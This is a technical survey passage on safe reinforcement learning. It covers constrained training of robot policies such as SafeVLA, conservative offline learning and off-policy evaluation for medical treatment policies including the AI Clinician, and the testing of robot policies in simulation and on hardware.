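Discounting costs gives later safety violations less weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts about 13% as much as one at the start. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, notes that setting the discount factor for costs to 1 removes this effect.

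The usual way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which brings the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − λC, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains. The penalty is back, but now the algorithm adjusts its size after each round of training:

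λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

λ rises when the policy causes more harm than the limit allows and falls when it causes less. The step size η controls how fast λ changes.

Suppose the limit on the probability of harm for the earlier policies A and B is 0.05, λ starts at 0, and η = 100. Training first selects A, which exceeds the limit by 0.03, so λ rises by 3. After twelve such rounds λ is 36, and B scores higher. B is 0.03 below the limit, so λ drops back to 33 and training selects A again. From then on the two policies alternate. Their average return is 9 and their average harm probability is 0.05, but a developer who stops training gets either A, which exceeds the limit, or B.

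*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats this as a general weakness. A learner can oscillate around the best safe policy, violating the limit heavily in some rounds and compensating in others, and still look acceptable on average. Neural network policies usually change more gradually than the learner in the two-policy example, so the oscillations may be small in practice.

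### What a limit on the average permits

The best solution to the example is to choose between A and B by a coin toss at the start of each episode. This mixture satisfies the limit and has a return of 9, compared with 8 for B alone. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that a policy may need to act partly at random to meet a limit exactly.

It also uses A half the time. Of 1,000 patients, 500 would get A, which would harm 40 of them, and 500 would get B, which would harm 10. The total is 50, or 5%, which the limit allows. But half of the patients, chosen at random, would face a risk of 8%, four times that of the others. If the limit applied to each patient, A would be unacceptable and the developer would have to use B, with a return of 8.

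Averages can hide differences between groups in the same way. Suppose a tenth of patients have heart failure, and a policy harms 30% of them but only 2% of everyone else. The overall rate of harm is 4.8%, which is within the limit.

An even stricter constraint limits the risk of each action. It rules out any action that is too risky in the current state, even if the rest of the episode is safe. A limit on expected total cost cannot express this rule. Zhao argues that limits on expected cost may be insufficient when a rare violation is severe, and that such cases may need controls on individual actions and a clinician with authority to intervene. One such control is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action during use.

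Some methods keep a statistical limit but apply it to the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk, for example, is the average cost in the worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 5%. If harm has a cost of 1, policy B scores 0.4 on this measure because harm occurs in two of every five episodes in its worst 5%. The mixture scores 1 because harm occurs in all of them. B would meet a limit of 0.5, but A and the mixture would not. The drawback is that the estimate uses few episodes, only the worst 50 out of 1,000.

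### Constrained training of robot models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model that controls a mobile robot with an arm. The robot worked in simulated homes, where it had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The researchers defined five hazards:

- getting stuck or colliding in tight corners
- hitting something the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see
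- damaging fragile items near the target
- knocking down precariously placed objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Each recorded violation added 1 to the cost of an attempt, so a collision that lasted ten steps could add 10. The table compares three ways to further train a model that first learned by imitation. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cost per attempt.

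| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task only | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| Lagrangian method | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

The Lagrangian method had the lowest cost and the highest success rate on all three tasks. In a further comparison with several fixed penalties, none that met the cost limit matched the Lagrangian method's success rate. This is good evidence that, at least in simulation, constrained training can make a robot much less hazardous without making it less useful. The team also ran the pick-up task on a physical robot, but published videos rather than violation rates.

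Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit at 20% of the level that task-only training had settled at. This made the limit achievable, but it was based on the behaviour of an unsafe robot, not on an analysis of harm. For finding an object, the limit is about 2.3 per attempt, so a policy can satisfy it while committing two violations in every search. All violations also count equally, whether the robot brushes against a door frame or touches a hot stove. The researchers chose this for simplicity and say that real use would need costs weighted by severity.

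The policy also exceeded the limit in every condition tested outside training. Changing the colours, lighting or materials in the homes raised the safety cost of finding an object to between 2.5 and 3.2, though this was still far below the 12.4 of task-only training.

They also tested for hazards not covered in training, using the language model GPT-4 to suggest new categories such as getting stuck in doorways or knocking things over. The total cost in these categories was 0.5, compared with 11.1 after task-only training. However, more than 95% of the events in each new category also broke one of the original five rules, so the test provides little evidence about hazards that the designers had missed altogether.

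An average cost does not show how many attempts are free of violations. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, retested the SafeVLA method and counted an attempt as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a violation. On the navigation task from the same benchmark, the average cost was 1.8, close to the original figure, but the success rate was 59%. If the robot reached its goal about as often as in the original study (86.5%), nearly a third of its arrivals involved a violation.

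Tayal and Nambi propose replacing the average with a worst case. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin, positive when state s is safe and negative when it violates a rule. Leaving out discounting, they define the safety value of a state as:

V(s) = max over π of min over t of ℓ(s_t), starting from s

V(s) is the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. If V(s) is negative, a violation is already unavoidable. Because V(s) is a minimum, a long safe stretch cannot make up for one collision. A neural network estimates this value for each proposed action. Training optimizes only the task reward where the estimate is comfortably positive, and only safety elsewhere.

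Across five simulated environments, this raised the average rate of violation-free success from 37% to 50%, but the robot still failed or broke a rule in half of its attempts. The mathematical definition concerns the worst case, which the trained network only estimates from limited data and another model's evaluation of camera images.

*SafeDojo* combines a Lagrangian limit with practice inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would show after each movement, so collisions during training damage nothing. In the test with the box, the resulting policy completed 76% of attempts, and 70% without contact. SafeVLA completed 40%, and 36% without contact. With only 50 attempts per method, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, but chance would not easily explain the difference. In simulation, the advantage was smaller, at 53% safe success against 45%, and it disappeared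 when the obstacles were in new positions.

The same study casts some doubt on how much the automatic multiplier helps. On one simulated task, turning off its adjustment changed safe success only from 48% to 46%. Its starting value mattered far more. Safe success was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training used only 20 to 100 updates, too few for the multiplier to recover from a poor start, so the developers still had to tune a penalty by hand.

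Meeting the limit in training was also weak evidence of safe behaviour. *SafeDojo* defines cost as the predicted probability of contact, averaged over the 16 riskiest steps of an attempt, and limits it to 0.2. On that same task, the average predicted cost was 0.10, yet the arm touched the obstacle in 28% of test attempts. The paper warns that a low predicted cost does not establish safety in use. Constrained training also leaves nothing in place to stop a bad movement later. *VLSA* (2025) makes this criticism of SafeVLA and proposes a separate safety layer that acts while the robot is running.

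### Conservative learning from medical records

The Lagrangian method needs a new estimate of harm every time the policy changes. A simulator can provide one for a robot, but hospital records only show what happened after the decisions doctors made. Offline reinforcement learning for treatment is therefore usually designed to limit a different problem, the tendency to overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in the records.

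Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, lowers the estimated value of such actions. Training minimises:

α(E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)]) + ½E[(Q(s, a) − Q_target)²]

The second part is the ordinary error in the estimated return Q. The first part pushes down the values of actions that the learned policy μ would choose and pushes up the values of actions that the doctors, β, did choose. If the program stores a separate value for every state and dose, the solution at each update is:

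Q(s, a) = Q_target − α(μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

Suppose α is 1 and the learned policy picks a certain dose half the time. If doctors gave that dose to 2% of similar patients, the dose's estimated value falls by 0.5/0.02 − 1, or 24 points. On a scale where survival scores 15 and death scores −15, a drop that large rules the dose out. If doctors gave it to 60%, the estimate rises slightly, by 0.17. This adjustment would discourage minimal treatment for the sickest patients, the mistake that Gottesman and colleagues found.

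Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy is very likely not to exceed its true value. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for an individual action that doctors often chose can still be too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as a common range for α.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) describes another way to avoid the problem. Implicit Q-learning never evaluates an action outside the dataset. It estimates the value of the better recorded actions in each state using an expectile, an average that gives more weight to high values. If two equally common actions have values of 2 and 10, their mean is 6. An expectile that weights values above it nine times as heavily as those below is 9.2, close to the better action's value. The policy then learns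 to copy the recorded actions that did well by this standard.

Both methods discourage unfamiliar actions, but familiar actions can be harmful. A method that stays close to the records can repeat doctors' common mistakes, such as the fluid overdosing that Festor and colleagues counted. It will also discourage a new and better treatment because few doctors have used it.

A more serious problem arises when the records omit information that doctors acted on. For example, 1,000 patients might have identical records but look different at the bedside. Doctors see that 500 are short of fluid and give them more, and 5% of these patients die. The other 500 look overloaded, so the doctors withhold fluid, and 15% die because they were sicker to begin with. If survival scores 15 points and death −15, giving fluid has an average return of 13.5 and withholding it 10.5. For a policy that always gives fluid,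 conservative Q-learning with α at 1 adjusts these values to only 12.5 and 11.5, because both choices are common in the data. The policy therefore recommends fluid for everyone, including the 500 overloaded patients whom more fluid could seriously harm.

More records of the same kind would not correct this error. Zhao writes that these algorithms "cannot repair unidentified causal effects", meaning effects that the available data cannot separate from the doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment. The algorithms are cautious in how they handle statistics, but this does not establish that a treatment is safe.

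Some designers add explicit medical rules to a learned policy. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, restrict their policy to treatments that similar patients in the records received often enough. They also check each recommendation against permitted ranges for vital signs and a list of drugs the patient must not receive. They have tested this combination only on synthetic patients.

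## Evaluating treatment policies on past patient records

Before doctors try a learned treatment policy on patients, its developers need to estimate how those patients would fare. They usually have only records of what doctors did, so they rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's performance from data recorded while others made the decisions.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to past patients whose treatment matched the new policy. In the form that Gottesman and colleagues set out, the estimated value of a new policy π_e from N patients is:

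V = (1/N) Σ wₙGₙ, where wₙ = Π π_e(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

Here Gₙ is the return of patient n, π_b is the doctors' policy, and the product runs over all of the patient's time steps. Most learned policies recommend one action in each state, so π_e is 1 for that action and 0 for every other. If the doctor's action differs from the recommended one at even a single step, the weight is zero and the patient drops out of the estimate.

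If doctors chose the policy's recommended action half the time at each of 10 steps, the chance that a record matches the policy throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Of 10,000 patients, about 10 match and get a weight of 1,024 each, while the other 9,990 get a weight of zero. The return is 1 for survival and 0 for death. If 8 of the 10 matching patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 8 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 82%. If 12 records had matched by chance and 10 of those patients had survived, the estimate would have been 102%, which is impossible.

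Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ wₙGₙ / Σ wₙ

The two outcomes in the example now give estimates of 80% and 83%. This kind of estimate always stays within the range of outcomes that patients had, but it has a bias that shrinks as the number of patients grows. The estimate in the example still rests on about ten people, so its margin of error is around 25 percentage points.

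Both versions assume coverage, meaning that in every state where the policy recommends an action, doctors sometimes chose that action. They also require the probability that doctors chose each action, which developers have to estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, warns that the result depends critically on this estimate. If doctors chose the recommended action 50% of the time at each step and the developers' model puts it at 45%, the weight of a record that matches the policy is 2.9 times too large after 10 steps. The weighted version cancels such an error only if it affects all patients equally.

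### Effective sample size

The effective sample size expresses how many equally weighted patients would carry as much information as the weighted ones. A common formula is:

ESS = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. If ten patients have a weight of 1 and an eleventh has a weight of 100, it is about 1.2.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 for a random policy on 500 sepsis patients, because a single patient carried almost 99% of the weight. Gottesman and colleagues instead counted patients with nonzero weight, and found that only 25 of 3,855 test patients contributed to the estimate for their learned policy. Those 25 patients had shorter records, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients.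 Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state, only 167 patients had nonzero weight.

A policy that stays close to current practice is easier to evaluate. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that decides once a day whether to give a hospital patient a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. The policy leaves the decision to the doctor in 36 of its 60 states, where the choice seemed to make little difference. Its evaluation on 6,805 hospital stays had an effective sample size of 3,168. Without the option of leaving decisions to the doctor, no candidate policy reached an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation data.

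The estimated reduction in mortality was correspondingly modest, from 6.2% to 5.7%, and its 95% confidence interval just included zero. Among stays that included one of the two states where the policy overruled most doctors, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an effective sample size of 550 out of 2,152.

### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimators

Fitted Q-evaluation does not need whole records that match the policy. It trains a model Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards. The program repeatedly adjusts the model towards this target for each recorded step:

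Q(s, a) ← r + γ Σ π_e(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the actions a′ that the policy might choose in the next state s′. Suppose that after a certain dose, 70% of patients become stable and 30% unstable. If the policy's next treatment has a survival rate of 95% in stable patients and 60% in unstable ones, the estimated survival rate for the dose is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60%, or 84.5%. The two survival rates can come from different patients than the 70% and 30% figures.

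Joining records this way works only if the Markov assumption holds. Where doctors rarely gave the recommended treatment, the model has to extrapolate, and later estimates build on the result. Developers also sometimes skip the separate evaluation and report the Q values from training. These values tend to be too high because training picks the actions with the highest estimates, including estimates that are high by mistake. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, the values from training were 5 to 131 times those from fitted Q-evaluation across about 450 runs.

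Doubly robust estimators combine a model with importance weights. For a single decision, the estimate for each patient is:

V_DR = V̂(s) + ρ(r − Q̂(s, a)), where ρ = π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's estimates for the policy and for the action the patient received. The second part uses the actual outcome to correct the model's estimate. Suppose the model predicts 80% survival after the recommended dose, the true figure is 70%, and doctors gave that dose to half of the patients. Patients who did not receive it count as 0.8. Patients who received it have a weight of 2, so a survivor counts as 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 and a death as 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.8, an average of 0.6. The overall average is 0.7, which is the true survival rate even though the model was wrong. If the model is right, wrong weights do not bias the estimate, because the corrections average to zero. For longer sequences,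 the estimator applies the same correction at every step. Some clinical studies, such as *DeepEN* (2025) on tube feeding in intensive care, use fitted Q-evaluation to build the model.

The method fails when both parts are poor. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, and their unweighted estimates, including the doubly robust one, were wrong by many orders of magnitude. A purely model-based estimate gave their learned policy a value of about 70, although 50 would already have meant that no patient died. The learned policy appeared better than the doctors under the weighted doubly robust estimator, but that estimate included some of the model's upward bias. A weighted estimator without a model showed no clear advantage for the learned policy. It also gave the highest value to never treating anyone, because the only records that match such a policy belong to patients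 who were well enough to need neither drug.

### Unmeasured confounding

A confounder is a factor that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Confounding is unmeasured when the factor is missing from the data, as when sicker patients get different treatment for reasons nobody recorded. Every estimator described so far assumes there is no unmeasured confounding.

No estimator can detect the problem in the earlier example, where 1,000 patients had identical records but the half who looked overloaded received no fluid. For a policy that gives everyone fluid, importance sampling weights each of the 500 treated patients by 2 and estimates a mortality of 5%, the rate among those patients. Fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust estimator also give 5%. The effective sample size is high, at 500, and all the methods agree, yet the policy could kill many of the overloaded patients.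 Zhao therefore advises using agreement between estimators as a diagnostic without ignoring the assumptions they share.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* evaluates a treatment policy using a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. It relies mainly on fitted Q-evaluation because the effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the data. The policy appeared slightly better than doctors, and the difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Adding an intermediate reward made the evidence look far stronger (p = 0.0002). A reader following standard practice could have taken this for a real benefit, but the paper attributes it to confounding.

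The same doubt applies to Lee and colleagues' policy. In the two patient states where it differed from what most doctors did, it always recommended the diuretic, which doctors gave about a third of the time. These patients tended to have mild kidney impairment, which could explain why doctors often didn't give the drug. The data included kidney measurements, but the doctors may have had other reasons that it didn't include.

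A sensitivity analysis can show how strong an unrecorded reason would have to be to change the conclusion. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) estimates a policy's value when the true transition probabilities may differ from the observed ones by up to a factor of Λ. For one policy in a sepsis simulator, the estimate was 0.53 with no allowance for error, 0.52 with Λ at 2 and 0.34 with Λ at 4. Clinicians then have to judge whether an error of a factor of 4 is plausible.

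### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician is the best-known use of off-policy evaluation in medicine. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital, grouping patients' conditions into 750 states and calculating the best of 25 dose combinations for each. As a precaution, they excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times.

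The team built 500 versions, each from a different grouping of patients, and evaluated them by weighted importance sampling on patients held out from training. They kept the version with the highest lower confidence bound and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. On a scale from −100 to +100, the doctors' treatment had a median value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the policy's value was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians", but said it needed clinical trials. Imperial College London's announcement was headlined "AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients".

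A value of 84.5 is suspiciously high. Gottesman and colleagues relate value to mortality m roughly as V ≈ 100γᵀ(1 − 2m), where γ is the discount factor and T is the number of steps in a stay. With the AI Clinician's γ of 0.99 and an average of about 14 steps, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% in the test data, while the AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Even with no discounting, which would suit very short stays, 84.5 corresponds to 8%, about half the mortality in the test data. According to the 2018 paper, 10 to 15 years of searching for new treatments had failed to reduce sepsis deaths, so halving them by adjusting two existing treatments would be very surprising.

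To allow for disagreements, the team assumed that the policy takes its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. No weight is then zero, but many are tiny. If the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other actions, a step where the doctor chose one of those actions has a ratio of about 0.0042, assuming doctors choose that action 10% of the time. If the doctor instead chose the recommended action, and doctors do so half the time, the ratio is 1.98. One disagreement therefore makes a patient's weight about 475 times smaller than an agreement at the same step would.

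The link between matching doses and low mortality is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between given and recommended doses for their own sepsis policy and found the same U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. A random policy and one that never treats anyone produced curves of the same shape. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so a large gap mostly identifies sick patients. Komorowski and two of his four AI Clinician co-authors also co-wrote this analysis, which appeared five months before the AI Clinician paper.

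Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published the most detailed criticism in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in the original paper's results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance sampling ignores hard cases, because a policy that departs from the doctors' treatment of dying patients is not penalized for their deaths. They also rebuilt the method with data from 5,366 patients, and their version recommended no treatment for one patient while that patient's blood pressure stayed low for hours.

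Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use with patients. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used their own model and included only patients who had received both treatments, and that one chosen patient proves little. These objections are fair, and the rebuilt policy cannot show what the original would have recommended.

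The reply explained that importance sampling discards anyone who received a drug when it scores the no-drug policy, so the score reflects only the healthiest patients. It argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This answers the charge that the AI Clinician scored well by withholding treatment, but it also concedes that the estimator can score two policies on different kinds of patients, which undermines the comparison between 84.5 and 56.9. The reply does not give an effective sample size, which would help show how much this matters. It reports that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less, and at 5% only one record in 400 would match the recommendations for two steps in a row.

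Jeter and colleagues wrongly wrote that the AI Clinician learned to avoid treating very sick patients because of importance sampling. Training did not use importance sampling. The bias could have entered later, when the AI Clinician's developers used importance sampling to choose one of 500 versions. The choice of version can greatly affect which treatments are recommended. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed on only 26% of treatment choices. Testing the chosen version on records from new hospitals guards against picking one that scored well by chance, but not against a bias that the estimator has at every hospital.

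The dispute left the AI Clinician's benefit unproven. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), another sepsis study, abandoned statistical off-policy evaluation because an obviously bad policy can score very well on it. Later work on the AI Clinician mostly addressed other questions. Festor and colleagues analyzed its safety, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined how clinicians respond to its advice.

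### The effect of fixed time bins

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the AI Clinician for grouping data into four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor. The averaged record may then show a patient with normal pressure receiving a vasopressor, and a policy could learn that this is good treatment. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise. By 2025 nearly all sepsis studies had adopted four-hour blocks, according to *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

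Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured the harm such bins can cause. In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, they first found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which staff reduced or stopped insulin after a low reading, with a median delay of 8 minutes.

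To avoid giving a policy information from the future, researchers should pair the actions in one bin with the measurements from the bin before. But if a measurement and the response to it fall in the same bin, this pairing reverses their order. Suppose glucose rises at 10:20 and a nurse raises the insulin rate at 10:34. With bins from 4:00 to 8:00 and 8:00 to noon, the nurse seems to be responding to the normal glucose of the early morning, and the rise at 10:20 looks like a result of the extra insulin. More than 70% of measurements and their responses fell in the same bin. The share was high even with one-hour bins, as a delay of 14 minutes would suggest, and it grew with wider bins. Averaging within bins also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

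Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial to see whether this harms patients. They used the UVA/Padova simulator, a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before human trials of automatic insulin systems. Each virtual patient has individual traits such as insulin sensitivity and speed of digestion. The team used 30 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children, and assigned 18 to training, 6 to validation and 6 to testing.

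The policy observes glucose, the current insulin rate, the time of day and recent carbohydrate intake, and sets a new insulin rate. The reward for a glucose level of x milligrams per decilitre uses a published risk index, g:

g(x) = 15.09 × (ln(x)^1.084 − 5.381)²

The reward is 5.1 − g(x), multiplied by 10 if positive. It is about 48 at a healthy level of 100, close to zero at 70 and 180, and about −10 at 50 and 250. An extreme level ends the 48-hour run early and adds a penalty of 10,000.

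In the modified simulator, each decision stayed in force for a random period between 10 minutes and 2 hours. A partly trained policy stood in for a competent but imperfect doctor and generated 10 million steps of data. Frost and colleagues prepared four versions of this dataset: one with the original timings, one with a separate decision every 10 minutes, and two with the data grouped into bins of 2 and 4 hours. They trained three algorithms 50 times each on every version: conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and behavioural cloning, which only imitates the doctor.

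With the original timings, conservative and implicit Q-learning both clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. When the data were grouped into four-hour bins, every algorithm did worse than the doctor, and performance was up to 60% lower than with the original timings. Imitation also failed, as almost every run of the cloned policy trained on binned data ended early because of an extreme glucose level.

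Retrospective evaluation revealed none of this. With the original timings, fitted Q-evaluation predicted the performance of the two Q-learning methods reasonably well. With binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved. Training and evaluation used the same distorted records, so both rewarded the same mistakes. This matters widely because 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had resampled their data, and only three had tested their policies prospectively in people.

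The size of the effect may differ for other treatments. The simulator presents only four observations, so averaging one of them loses more information than it would in a record with 48. The timing of decisions was random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Simulated decisions lasted about 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour bin merged nearly four of them, but it would merge fewer for some hospital treatments that change more slowly. The team tested on only six virtual patients and did not try algorithms that learn an explicit model of the patient. The trial therefore does not show how much the AI Clinician's value was overestimated, but it does show that a policy can pass a standard evaluation even when it is worse than the doctor it learned from.

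### What a credible study should report

Perera and colleagues describe evaluation across healthcare studies as largely inconsistent. Zhao proposes a standard "evidence card" for each study, and much of it answers the failures described above. Together with the recommendations of Gottesman and of Frost and their colleagues, it suggests that a retrospective study should report:

- **The patients behind the estimate.** This means the effective sample size and the spread of the weights for every policy, as well as how the heavily weighted patients differ from the rest.
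- **Estimates from at least two families of method, with confidence intervals.** Zhao regards disagreement between them as a result in itself, which researchers should not hide by choosing the most favourable figure.
- **Simple comparisons.** These include doctors' actual practice and basic clinical rules. Random dosing and no treatment are useful too, because an estimator that ranks them above the doctors is not measuring benefit.
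- **Coverage in the states that matter.** A study should say how often the policy departs from practice and what share of its decisions lack adequate data, especially for the sickest patients.
- **Results on patients who played no part in training or tuning.** Patients from later years and other hospitals make the test harder.
- **Possible confounders.** Clinicians should check which reasons for treatment are missing from the records, and a sensitivity analysis should show how strong a missing reason would have to be to reverse the result.
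- **Stability.** The researchers should repeat the analysis with other reasonable rewards and other ways of grouping patients.
- **Timing.** The study should state what doctors knew at each decision and how it divided time. If it used fixed bins, it should also evaluate the policy on records with their original timings.

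## Testing robot policies and measuring rare failures

Developers can test a robot policy by running it, putting the objects back and running it again, rather than inferring its performance from records of other people's decisions. They usually start in simulation, move on to physical trials, search deliberately for failures and repeat some tests in unfamiliar settings. These tests can show which of two policies is better and reveal many kinds of failure, but it is far harder to show that dangerous failures are as rare as machine safety standards require.

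### Simulation and its gap from reality

Developers can run a task thousands of times in a physics simulator with different friction, object weights, lighting and starting positions. The results differ from real-world results because the simulator only approximates how objects touch, how cloth and liquids move, and what the cameras see.

Simulation can underestimate a policy's real-world success rate as well as overestimate it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) tested policies both in simulation and on physical robots. The team expected higher success rates in simulation, which has fewer sources of uncertainty, but success rates on two tasks were higher on the physical robots. For turning a mug the right way up, the likely cause was that the simulator's time limit cut off attempts that might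 still have succeeded, while human operators let them continue. The team has not explained the result for the other task, placing a kiwi in the centre of a table.

Some newer simulators are learned video models, as in *SafeDojo*. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, checked one against more than 1,600 physical trials of a two-armed robot. Its predicted success rates were too low, but it ranked eight versions of a policy accurately. To measure errors in ranking, they used:

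MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator reverses the order of i and j, otherwise 0]

R is the real success rate. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real attempts, and the simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order. The first policy contributes 0, and the other two contribute 0.05 each, the gap between their real success rates, so the average is 0.033. When Choromanski and colleagues used the simulator to rank changes of scene by how much they would lower a single policy's performance, the score was 0.06.

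Rankings therefore seem to carry over from simulation to physical robots better than success rates do. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark that varies what a robot sees, hears and has to do, also reports that trends in simulation matched those on hardware. A failure in simulation is worth checking on a physical robot. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because the simulator may leave out whatever would have caused one. The video model handled contact with small objects poorly, sometimes made objects appear from nowhere and covered only eight seconds at a time. Measurements of contact force, such as those Mulkana and colleagues compared with a 50-newton limit, particularly need a physical check.

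### Comparing policies on hardware

Physical trials are slow, so most studies run few of them. If policies succeed about half the time and each is tested in 50 trials, their success rates must differ by at least about 28 percentage points for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 trials per policy, they must differ by at least about 14 points.

The Toyota team's study is one of the most careful so far. The team trained a general policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it for individual tasks, and compared it with policies trained on only one task. It ran 1,800 physical trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and usually ran 200 per combination in simulation. The operators did not know which policy they were running. They ran every policy once from each starting arrangement, in random order, and positioned the objects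 to match an image overlaid on the camera view.

Across all tasks combined, the fine-tuned policies did better than the single-task ones, both in simulation and on hardware, but the evidence for individual tasks was often inconclusive. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policies were clearly better on 2 of 3 physical tasks from their original training data but only 3 of 16 simulated ones. When the team changed the conditions, they were clearly better on 10 of the 16 simulated tasks. The team made the tasks hard enough to bring success rates near 50%, so that differences would show. Those rates are therefore a poor measure of how reliable the robots would be at work.

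If researchers use an ordinary statistical test, check the results after every few trials, and stop once one policy looks better, the chance of a false finding rises well above the nominal 5%. Sequential tests allow repeated checking. The method in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores that count partial success. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several policies and assigns more trials to those that are hard to tell apart. It can use a simulator to decide which trials to run first. A poor simulator slows the process but doesn't invalidate the ranking.

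### Unfamiliar settings

Robot policies usually succeed less often in settings that differ from their training, and sometimes they never succeed. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested 12 vision-language-action models on six capabilities, in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, without further training. Of the 72 scores in unfamiliar conditions, 71 were lower than the matching score in familiar conditions, and 32 were zero.

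Choromanski and colleagues found that adding an unfamiliar soft toy to the scene affected their best policy least, putting a coloured cloth on the table affected it more, and asking it to pick up a new object affected it most. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar object, a banana, which a person nearby might not expect.

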